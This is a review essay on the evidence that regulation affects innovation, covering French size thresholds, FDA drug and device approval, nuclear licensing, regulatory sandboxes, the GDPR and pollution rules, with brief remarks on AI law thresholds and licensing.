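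In these tests, a 1 per cent increase in regulation was associated with 0.014 to 0.025 percentage points less growth, though the paper's abstract gives 0.028. Coffey and McLaughlin multiply 0.028 by the 36 per cent cut in regulation and conclude that the reform raised growth by about 1 percentage point. But their equation links the growth of output to the growth of rules, not to their number, so the extra growth should stop when the rules stop falling. The reform would then have raised output once, by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Extra growth of 1.4 points every year from 2001 to 2015 would have raised it by more than 20 per cent.

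The rule counts therefore don't explain most of British Columbia's improvement. Errors in the counts could mask a larger effect, and the counts cover only regulations, while more than half of the province's requirements were in guidance documents. Even so, this evidence is much weaker than the 4.4-point and 1.4-point estimates suggest.

Jones, a supporter of the reform who worked for a Canadian small-business lobby, argues that health, safety and the environment did not suffer. If she is right, the deleted rules did little good. Rules about nails and golf courses probably didn't cost much either. A government that chooses what to delete usually starts with rules that nobody wants to defend.

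### French firms that stop short of 50 employees

A French firm with 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a health and safety committee, have a union representative, and set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. Many firms stay just below the threshold, producing a cluster of firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees that does not appear in US data.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether these firms also invent less. They combined tax records with patent filings from 1994 to 2007 for about 182,000 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when first observed. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, drops suddenly just before 50 employees and then rises again more slowly. Firms just below the threshold have less reason to invent, because a successful invention brings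 in more business and the hiring that follows would take them over it.

The dip alone doesn't prove that firms invent less because of the duties. Firms with no ambition to grow may settle at 49 employees, while inventive ones grow past that size quickly. That would lower the share of firms with patents just below the threshold even if no firm had changed its research plans.

Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at how firms of different sizes responded to rising export demand. They measured demand by how much each exporter's early destination countries later imported of the products it sold there, from everywhere except France. A firm that already sold car parts to China, for example, would have gained from China's car boom through no action of its own. Among about 20,600 exporting manufacturers, a 10 per cent increase in demand led to about 1.1 per cent more patents. Larger firms generally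 responded more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase. The estimate for them is negative, which the theory doesn't predict, but it is imprecise.

This is the best evidence in the study because foreign demand does not depend on a small French firm's plans, and the result held when the three economists allowed each firm its own trend in patenting. They cite another study that found more innovation in Spain after the government relaxed a labour rule that applied only to firms of a certain size or larger.

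### From a gap at 49 employees to a national loss

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which a firm is a set of products, and each successful innovation adds a product and the workers who make it. The duties act as a tax on the profits of every firm with 50 or more employees. They discourage innovation by firms just below the threshold, because one more product would trigger the tax, and by firms above it, because each new product earns a little less.

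The size of the tax comes from how much more slowly patenting rises with size above 50 employees than below 45:

slope above 50 ÷ slope below 45 = (1 − tax)^(1/(η − 1))

η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The three economists took a value of 1.5 from earlier research, so doubling innovation multiplies its cost by 2.8. The ratio of the slopes, 1.709 and 1.801, is 0.949. When η is 1.5 the exponent is 2, so a tax of 2.6 per cent gives 0.974 squared, which is also 0.949.

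In the model, this tax lowers total innovation by 5.7 per cent and cuts France's growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 per cent a year. Welfare falls by at least 2.2 per cent, measured as the share of consumption people would give up to be rid of the duties. Earlier studies that ignored innovation put the loss at 1.3 to 3.4 per cent, so including innovation roughly doubles the estimated loss.

About 80 per cent of the lost innovation comes from firms innovating less at a given size, mostly firms already above the 50-employee threshold. The dip just below the threshold contributes little because few firms are there at any one time. The national estimate therefore depends mainly on the difference between the two slopes. That difference is 0.09, and the standard error of the lower slope alone is 0.105, so the data are consistent with no difference. The table shows how the estimated loss changes with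 the assumptions.

| Version of the estimate | Loss of innovation |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 5.7% |
| Research costs rise more slowly (η = 1.3) | 9.2% |
| Research costs rise faster (η = 2) | 2.9% |
| Tax at the 25th percentile of its likely range | 1.0% |
| Tax at the 75th percentile of its likely range | 10.5% |
| Exporting manufacturers only | 15.2% |

The last row has independent support, because estimating the tax from firms' responses to foreign demand gives almost the same loss, 14.4 per cent. Aghion and colleagues also found no flattening at 50 employees in British and American data, which suggests that the French pattern is not just a general feature of larger firms. The evidence that the duties reduce innovation is good, and much stronger than the evidence for the national figure.

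The estimated loss also depends on how the model treats the duties. If they were purely a fixed compliance cost, a firm with 80 employees would already have paid it, growing to 90 would cost nothing extra, and most of the estimated loss would disappear. The works council's budget does grow with payroll, but a safety committee probably doesn't cost much more at 90 employees than at 80. The lasting effect on growth also comes from the model, which assumes that French growth depends only on innovation in France. France adopts much of its technology from abroad, so less French innovation might mostly lower the level of output rather than permanently slow its growth.

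### Small improvements and breakthroughs

The harm falls on patents for small improvements. The dip below 50 employees and the weak response to new demand are both clear among the 90 per cent of patents that later inventors cited least. Among the 10 per cent they cited most, the dip is barely visible, and firms near the line responded to new demand much as others did.

Suppose the duties cost a firm €100,000 a year. An improvement worth €80,000 a year is not worth making if it requires hiring a fiftieth employee, but a breakthrough worth €2 million still is. Firms just below the threshold therefore give up small improvements but have little reason to give up large ones.

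Aghion and colleagues repeated the test with a different measure of novelty, which compared each patent's wording with that of earlier patents in the same field. The two measures were only weakly correlated, but the results were similar. They also found that the duties did not hold back patents for automation, which lets a firm produce more without hiring.

The findings on breakthroughs are not settled. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2014 study of multinational companies that found the opposite, that strict job protection reduced radical but not incremental innovation. That study compared countries, which differ in many other ways, and examined dismissal rules rather than duties that begin at a certain company size. Allowing for both types of patent lowers the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3 per cent of innovation and 2.1 per cent of welfare, because incremental improvements are numerous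 and still valuable. The model includes no benefits from the duties, although Aghion and colleagues note that a works council may build trust between staff and managers.

The French results measure the effect of a threshold, not of the volume of regulation. If France raised the threshold from 50 employees to 250, the number of restrictions in its laws would stay the same, but far fewer firms would have a reason to stay small. If it applied the duties to every firm, the dip at 49 would disappear, but the smallest firms would face a new cost. Thresholds in AI laws, which lawmakers usually set by computing power or revenue, could also give firms a reason to stay just below them.

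## Prior approval: drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors

Under prior approval, a firm has to wait for a regulator's permission, as AI developers would under some licensing proposals. A French firm that reaches 50 employees, by contrast, can keep selling while it takes on new duties. Drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors have been subject to prior approval for decades. In all three industries, it made new products slower and more expensive to develop, and although some of the delays faded, other losses lasted.

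### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962 a US company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within a set time. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe, the alarm helped pass a stricter law, although the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the old one. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline for objecting, and gave the agency control over human trials.

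Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 change in the law, he fitted an equation to data for 1948 to 1962, relating new drugs to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the change in the law.

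That conclusion depends heavily on the prediction. Drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation, fitted to only 15 yearly observations, predicted a recovery that never came, and this missing recovery accounts for more than half of the estimated loss of 25 drugs a year. The equation also left out anything that might have made discoveries harder, so if chemists were running out of easy targets, Peltzman's method would have counted the resulting decline as an effect of the law.

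Defenders of the law replied that the missing drugs were mostly worthless. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that the flow of truly important drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman had tested a version of this argument using American Medical Association ratings. Of 80 rated drugs from 1960 to 1962, 16 were rated possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

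The share of doubtful drugs therefore halved, which suggests that the law screened some out. But if those shares applied to all new chemical entities, the number of doubtful ones fell by about 7 a year and the number of effective ones by nearly 19, so about three-quarters of the lost drugs would have worked. Many of them may have added little to existing treatments, since a drug can count as effective even if four similar ones are already on sale. The ratings also leave out combinations of existing drugs, which the association often criticised and which made up most of the other products that disappeared.

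Peltzman estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He inferred the value of new drugs from what people paid for them, and his article did not cover the law's effects on safety.

### Britain as a comparison

The FDA later argued instead that drug research was maturing everywhere. Drug introductions had fallen in England, France and Germany as well as in the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this explanation in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. Scientific difficulties and fear of another thalidomide should have affected companies in both countries.

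The three economists measured research productivity as the number of new drugs a country's industry discovered and introduced per inflation-adjusted dollar of earlier research spending. The table sets each country's 1966–70 figure at 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain by the late 1960s. Research was therefore getting harder in both countries, and Peltzman was wrong to blame the 1962 US law for the entire decline. Grabowski and colleagues used the British trend to represent everything except regulation, and estimated that the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs.

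The estimate may be too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet American rules. The steeper British fall after 1970, when Britain introduced its own stricter law, also fits the view that regulation matters. But the first row covers only two years, both close to the 1959 peak in American introductions. A later starting point makes the American decline look much less unusual.

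From 1962–66 onwards, America's research productivity fell no faster than Britain's. The law's effect therefore looks like a single large drop rather than a gap that widened every year. But the drop lasted, and each research dollar still produced fewer drugs long after companies had learned the new rules.

### When a wait becomes a lasting loss

Average FDA approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Part of this delay came from how the agency worked rather than the standard of proof. Between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, new managers in the responsible division later helped clear the backlog. From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Typical review times fell from about two years to about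 one by the end of the decade, even though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked.

A fixed delay makes products arrive later but does not slow the pace of innovation unless it also reduces the number of new products. It does that when it shortens the time a company has to earn back its research costs. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of application. If development and approval take 12 of those years, the company has 8 years of protected sales left, and another two-year wait removes a quarter of them. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes this problem under the European Union's device rules. European law can restore some lost patent time for drugs but not for devices. In one economic model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. That figure is a prediction,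 not an observed change, but shorter protection does have an effect, and it applies to every new product.

Removing approval barriers does not always encourage invention, however. The update *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 reform that made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. More companies entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that the extra competition discouraged the development of new drugs, but that patients' gains from lower prices outweighed this loss. It also finds unprecedented net benefits from the fast approval of vaccines in 2020. Fast approval can matter most in an emergency, when a few months' delay affects millions of people.

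### The first device of a new kind

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, such as many implants, generally have to run clinical trials. For most Class II devices, they only have to show substantial equivalence to a product already on sale. Class I devices, such as simple tubing, generally need no review, and the maker just registers its factory. A survey of 204 mostly young companies found that FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

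Earlier research had found that the first drug of a new type had an advantage at the FDA. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) found the opposite for medical devices approved from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new category spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval than the next company's device, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Fierce Biotech's *Study* estimates that the extra delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market.

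Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with approval times and that unclear procedure mattered far more. After the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the evidence, approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent. Drugs are more alike than devices and the FDA has regulated them for longer, as FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* notes, so a company with a new drug has a better idea of what the agency will ask for.

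Guidance may not be the only reason for the shorter waits. The FDA tends to write it after gaining experience with a type of device, and that experience would speed up reviews anyway. But guidance lets the agency share what it has learned with every applicant, including companies that have never dealt with it before.

The delay is temporary for any one type of device, because later companies benefit from the first one's experience, but it recurs with each new type, which starts with no guidance. Since rivals can use what the first company learns at its own expense, waiting to be second can be the better choice. Smaller companies seem to make that choice more often. Private firms with revenue below $500 million accounted for 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the first devices in new categories. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), calls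 this consistent with pioneering being relatively more expensive for firms with less money. The difference does not prove that the approval process kept small firms out, because they may also lack the engineers or hospital contacts that a new type of device requires.

### Moving devices to lighter classes

The FDA can move a type of device to a lower class once experience has shown that the risks are manageable. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that had moved with similar ones that had not, before and after each change. Among 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, patents and new product submissions rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison groups. Later patents cited the new patents more often, and investors valued them more highly.

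Entry by new firms rose by 600 per cent, from an average of one new firm per device type every ten years to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by roughly 850 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced. Some of the early increase came from products that companies had already developed or were selling in Europe. Patents rose more slowly and stayed high, which suggests that the change also led to new research.

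Companies described these reclassifications as unpredictable, and patenting had not been rising faster in the affected types beforehand. Both facts support the view that the lighter rules caused the gains. Removing the approval burden decades later produced a burst of invention in products that had been on the market for years. It should have made little difference if the burden had been a one-time cost that companies absorbed in the early years.

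The second group of device types moved from Class II to Class I, which removed most advance review. The number of new firms patenting in these types rose by 72 per cent, and prices for procedures using the devices fell by 32 per cent. Total patents rose by 62 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group.

Reported hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 per cent after the move to Class I. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had given companies some protection in court, and that without it they invested more in safety because they faced larger damages if a product injured someone. Reported harm fell more at large companies, which can't escape big claims through bankruptcy as easily as small companies can. Deregulation brought no safety gain in a later group of devices that had already lost their legal protection. This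 supports the explanation, but it also means the safety gain depended on companies' liability in court as well as on lighter rules.

The health economist Matthew Fiedler questioned the injury data in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. The FDA's database of device problems began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many moves from Class II to Class I happened around the same time. Fiedler points out that the earlier counts were too small to show whether injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups of devices. Rogers answers that the law strictly enforces reporting of serious injuries. That is a reason to doubt that companies hid problems, but the early data are still too thin for that comparison.

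Rogers found no consistent change in serious harm after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The preferred estimate was an increase in hospitalisations, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 12 device types, the study could easily have missed a real increase. The FDA also chose types it already considered safe enough for lighter rules, so the results are weak evidence about devices that remain in Class III for good reason.

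An earlier draft, Rogers (2023), used claims from a single university hospital system and reported that procedure prices fell by 33 to 40 per cent after the move to Class II. The 2025 version used broader insurance data and found no clear change. Both versions found a rise in patents and market entry, so that finding is more reliable.

Rogers also found that older types of device tended to become safer after reclassification, while newer ones became riskier. By his estimate, reclassification starts to lower the share of serious incidents once a Class III type has been in use for about 30 years. More than 80 per cent of current Class III types are older than that. The 30-year figure comes from a straight line fitted to a small number of cases, so regulators should not treat it as a precise cut-off. The results suggest that strict review can be justified when a technology is new, and then persist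 long after the reason for it has gone. The FDA had a legal route to lighter treatment all along, but it took nearly ten years to move soft contact lenses to a lower class.

Early review also has benefits that the cost figures leave out. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, where many devices reach the market with less testing. They found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information about quality. Such information helps doctors choose better devices and helps companies prove that their products are good.

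### Reactors and rules that change during construction

A drug company finishes its tests before it asks for approval. Until 1989, an American electricity company needed two approvals for a reactor: a permit to start building, which it could get with an unfinished design, and a licence to operate once the plant was complete. Regulators could therefore add safety requirements when much of the concrete was already in place.

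A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety equipment in 1975, and a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with new requirements for fire protection, equipment and control rooms, which applied to plants under construction as well as new ones. Moving a cable costs little on a drawing, but in a half-built plant it means tearing out finished work while other crews wait.

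Delay also adds to the cost because the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing until it is finished. Suppose a company spends $5 billion in equal yearly amounts and borrows at 8 per cent. The total cost, including interest, is about $5.9 billion if construction takes five years and about $7.2 billion if it takes ten.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared construction costs, excluding interest, in seven countries. American reactors started in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those started a few years later and finished before the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1,800 to $2,500, and most of those still under construction at the time of the accident cost between $3,000 and $6,000. Construction times also grew, from around six years to more than ten for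 many plants.

Costs rose much more slowly in France, where one state-owned company built a few standard designs many times. Early French reactors of the main type took five or six years to build, but the last four, which used a new design, took about nine to twelve. In South Korea, costs fell by about half after the first reactor in the 1970s, and the country's standard model took around five years to build. France and Korea regulated reactors too, so a requirement for approval cannot by itself explain the rise in American costs. Repeating a settled design seems to have mattered more.

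The Korean figures need some caution because they came from the industry itself. In 2013 the Korean authorities found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for control cables, which forced reactors to shut and delayed new ones. Some of the low cost may therefore have come from weak checking. All these figures also leave out interest, which makes slow projects look cheaper than they were.

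It is hard to say how much of the rise in American nuclear construction costs came from safety rules. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

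Some soft costs come from regulation, however. When a rule changes during construction, much of the expense is for extra engineering, inspection and idle labour, which a count of the additional concrete and steel would miss. Poor management produces the same costs, and the two causes cannot be cleanly separated in the accounts.

Since 1989 an American company has been able to get one combined licence for a reactor design the regulator has already certified. The first new reactors built under this system, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were still finished about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at more than double the original estimate. Their builders had started with incomplete construction plans and suppliers who were out of practice at building reactors. American utilities had cancelled every reactor they ordered between the mid-1970s and the 2000s, partly because demand for electricity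 had begun to slow before the Three Mile Island accident.

The Vogtle nuclear project is evidence that a disruption to an industry can outlast the rules that helped cause it. When an industry stops building, engineers retire and suppliers close, so the people on the next project have to relearn the work. A regulator can speed up a slow procedure by hiring reviewers, as the FDA did, but making procedures clear again does not restore the industry's lost experience.

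### Supervised early access

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on real customers before it has met all the usual requirements, under limits the regulator sets. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for new financial technology. Companies applied in rounds until August 2021 and can now apply at any time. Accepted companies usually test for about six months with a limited number of customers.

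Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, estimated the effect of entering the sandbox by using differences in when companies entered. After entry, companies raised about 15 per cent more capital than comparable firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. These results are consistent with the sandbox lowering regulatory costs and giving investors better information about young companies.

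The regulator picked the sandbox companies for their promise, so they may still have been better than the others in ways the data do not record. Investors may also have treated acceptance as a sign of quality, in which case some of the money would probably have gone to equally good firms outside the sandbox. The study is therefore better evidence that a sandbox helps its participants than that it increases innovation across the industry.

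A sandbox addresses the problem that Stern found in devices, because the regulator learns about a new product during the test and the company learns what the regulator wants. It works best where a firm can limit the harm by limiting the number of customers and can compensate those who lose money. A firm cannot limit the harm from a trial reactor or an untested implant as easily. Vinals Musquera and Brennen support sandboxes but warn that they cannot replace stable legislation. A company that leaves a sandbox still needs permanent rules to sell under, and if those are unclear, it faces the same uncertainty later.

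## Rules on conduct: data privacy and pollution

Many rules, including privacy and pollution laws, let a company open and sell without asking permission but limit how it handles personal data or how much it emits. Most AI rules are of this kind, and economists have studied privacy and pollution laws for years.

### A privacy law that left almost no firm untouched

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as a person's consent, before they use personal data. They must let people see, correct and delete the data, and they must report breaches. A fine can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

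The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that targets people in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and it took effect in every member state on the same day. Researchers therefore have no clearly unaffected group of firms to use as a control. They have to compare European firms with American ones, firms that depend on European customers with firms that don't, or the same market before and after May 2018.

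### Apps that left and apps that never came

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Before GDPR, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. About 600,000 left around the time enforcement began, and the store shrank by almost a third during 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

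The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage, so losing them did users little harm. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that were never launched. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers seem to have been largely guessing which apps would succeed. If they had known, they would have launched the future hits despite the extra cost and dropped only weak ideas. From a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from the store. The loss would be about 13 per cent if apps were much closer substitutes for one another than the model assumes.

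Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no comparable fall.

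Some of Janßen and colleagues' evidence fits a purge of outdated apps as well as it fits their explanation. The departing apps had received few updates. They took this as a sign that developers had refused to pay for compliance, but a purge would remove the same apps. Within a year, 42 per cent of apps made in the EU had left, compared with between 38 and 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge would produce the same pattern.

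Google's clear-out explains the fall in new apps less well, because new apps also fell by half on Apple's store. That fall began before enforcement, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or found the market crowded. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The GDPR therefore suppressed some apps, but probably far fewer than the third of Google's store that disappeared.

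### Investors who stayed closer to home

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals, in which investors buy a share of young companies, in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, European companies received fewer and smaller deals than the trend elsewhere implied. The shortfall was largest for new, data-related and consumer-facing companies.

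The estimates all show a loss but differ on its size. An early draft reported 18 per cent fewer deals, according to ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018). A later press release from the research group DCI gave 26 per cent fewer deals and 34 per cent less money per deal, which together would mean that total investment had roughly halved. The trade publication AdExchanger reported a 36 per cent drop in investment. None of these figures shows how long the loss lasted, because the data ended within about a year of enforcement, according to a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

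Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated investors by location. Deals in Europe led by American investors fell by 21 per cent. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 per cent, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Distant investors find it harder to check whether a young company complies with an unfamiliar law, and in 2018 even the companies often did not know whether they complied. Many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the day enforcement began, and their choices affected the smaller firms that relied on them.

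Some American investors adapted by joining deals led by a European investor. The probability of a deal with both European and American investors rose by about 37 per cent, which offset part of the loss. This is a reason to expect some recovery as investors learn the law.

Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate the harm, as comparing industries can, because each deal that moves from Europe to America widens the gap by two deals. Jia and colleagues' evidence that American investors pulled back makes some such shift likely.

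### Less data, slightly higher costs

Better data exist on how companies changed their operations. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used monthly records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with firms operating only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. In the first year of enforcement, European firms stored 13 per cent less data than the American trend implied, and in the second year 26 per cent less. Their use of computing power was 8 per cent and then 15 per cent below the American trend. European firms did not necessarily delete anything, since their data may just have grown more slowly.

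To turn these changes into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data with computing. They found that the two are complements, so a firm that gives up data cannot easily make up for it by buying more processing power. They then calculated that firms changed their mix of storage and computing as they would have if data had become 22 per cent more expensive on average. The equivalent increase was smaller for large firms.

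The effect on total costs is much smaller. Data make up 23 per cent of what firms spend on storing and processing information, and information is a small part of the cost of most products. The table gives the results for three industries.

| Industry | Fall in data stored by the second year | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 25% | 28% | 0.62% |
| Services | 18% | 20% | 0.16% |
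| Manufacturing | 40% | 15% | 0.08% |

Manufacturers cut their storage most but had the smallest rise in the estimated cost of data. This is because the model infers that cost from how much storage firms use relative to computing, and manufacturers cut both heavily. Some of these cuts may have been unrelated to privacy, since European manufacturing slumped in 2018 and factories with fewer orders need less storage and computing. If so, the 40 per cent fall in storage overstates the law's effect, while the cost estimate is less affected.

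Across the industries studied, the extra costs come to €18.1 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of what firms spend on production. This estimate covers only costs that vary with a firm's inputs and output, so it omits fixed compliance costs. In industry surveys, estimates of compliance costs range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones. The €18.1 billion figure also omits products that firms never developed because the data they needed had become too expensive or too risky to hold.

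### Profits: an 8 per cent loss that shrank

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper on 61 countries, estimates that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed firms by 8 per cent and their sales by 2 per cent. It measures exposure by the share of each industry's output in each country that went to the EU, and tests whether firms in more exposed industries did worse after enforcement began. Critics of the GDPR often quote these estimates, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen still cited the paper in April 2026.

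The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), does not support those figures. It found no significant average effect on profits or sales in 31 countries. The working paper included European firms, which sell mostly to one another, so trouble in the European economy could have looked like an effect of the law. The published version left European firms out of the main analysis, measured exposure by sales to consumers rather than all sales, and controlled for growth in the European industries with which each firm's industry traded.

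Among technology firms with high exposure to European consumers, profits still fell by 2.1 per cent. Their sales did not change, which suggests that the law reduced profits by raising costs, not by driving away customers. One-off expenses rose sharply while ordinary operating expenses did not, and from 2019 the fall in profits was no longer statistically significant. Frey and Presidente conclude that most of the cost was probably temporary.

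That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Frey and Presidente's data contain about half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years, and almost none for 2020, so a continuing loss would have been hard to detect. Wage bills also rose, and a company has to pay a data protection officer every year. The firms in the data all held patents and were mostly large, which makes the study a poor guide to startups. Small firms lost more than large ones when size was measured by staff or assets, but not when it was measured by sales. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have shown that the GDPR caused the losses.

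Their results are compatible with Demirer and colleagues' finding that the cut in data use doubled in the second year, because a firm can finish paying for new systems and see its profits recover while still working with less data. When Demirer and colleagues extended their data, the gap in data use seemed to level off in late 2020 and early 2021 but had not closed, although the pandemic makes those months hard to interpret. The one-time cost of compliance therefore seems to have faded, while the change in how firms use data has lasted.

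### Safer products and stronger suppliers

The GDPR also seems to have changed what firms invent. Blind, Niebel and Rammer found that firms moved from radically new products towards improvements to existing ones, according to Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe. The French 50-employee rule had the opposite effect, discouraging small improvements more than breakthroughs. This may be because a known yearly cost rules out projects with small returns, while uncertainty about whether a new use of data is legal most discourages a company's most unusual ideas. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also suggest that uncertainty about compliance explains part of the shift under the GDPR.

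Large suppliers gained at first from the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined the outside companies that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but concentration remained higher in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most.

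Other studies found that the GDPR had no effect or some positive effects. Demirer and colleagues note that Zhuo and colleagues found no short-term effect on the agreements through which internet networks connect to each other. Studies of online advertising found that the average value of the remaining data rose, and that companies could better target advertisements at people who had agreed to share their data. Frey and Presidente found more patents in fields related to the GDPR and higher research spending by firms that bought digital services from Europe. Some of those patents cover ways of complying with the law, so they may improve privacy without making firms more productive.

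European politicians hoped that the law would create a strong European industry in privacy-protecting technology. Meyers and de Streel report that the United States leads that industry, and they credit its larger supply of risk capital and more flexible labour laws. A rule can create demand that foreign companies end up meeting.

### Testing Porter's claim on pollution

Pollution rules have a longer record, and much of the research on them tests the Porter hypothesis. A rise in clean-technology patents would support its weak form, that well-designed rules prompt some innovation. Only higher profits or productivity would support the strong form, that the gains from this innovation often exceed the cost of compliance.

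*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) tested how air pollution rules affect factories' productivity. Under the US Clean Air Act, factories that emit a pollutant face stricter rules in counties that the government identifies as failing the national standard for it. The paper compared these factories with similar ones elsewhere, using nearly 1.2 million yearly factory observations from 1972 to 1993.

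Total factor productivity was 2.6 per cent lower at polluting factories under the stricter rules. This understates the loss because some factories had raised their prices, which makes their output look larger, and the least productive may have closed. After correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues put the loss at 4.8 per cent, or about $21 billion a year, nearly 9 per cent of manufacturing profits at the time. Ozone rules reduced productivity the most, while carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise it, especially at oil refineries. The average loss is strong evidence against the strong form of Porter's claim for these rules. However, the estimate shows a lower level of productivity, not necessarily slower growth, and it doesn't count cleaner air as output.

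Evidence for the weak form comes from the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005. The EU caps total emissions from power stations and large industrial sites, and firms trade permits to emit within the cap. Only sites above a certain capacity have to take part. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) could therefore compare regulated firms with similar firms whose sites were too small to be covered. They found that the market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by up to 10 per cent, with no fall in their other patents.

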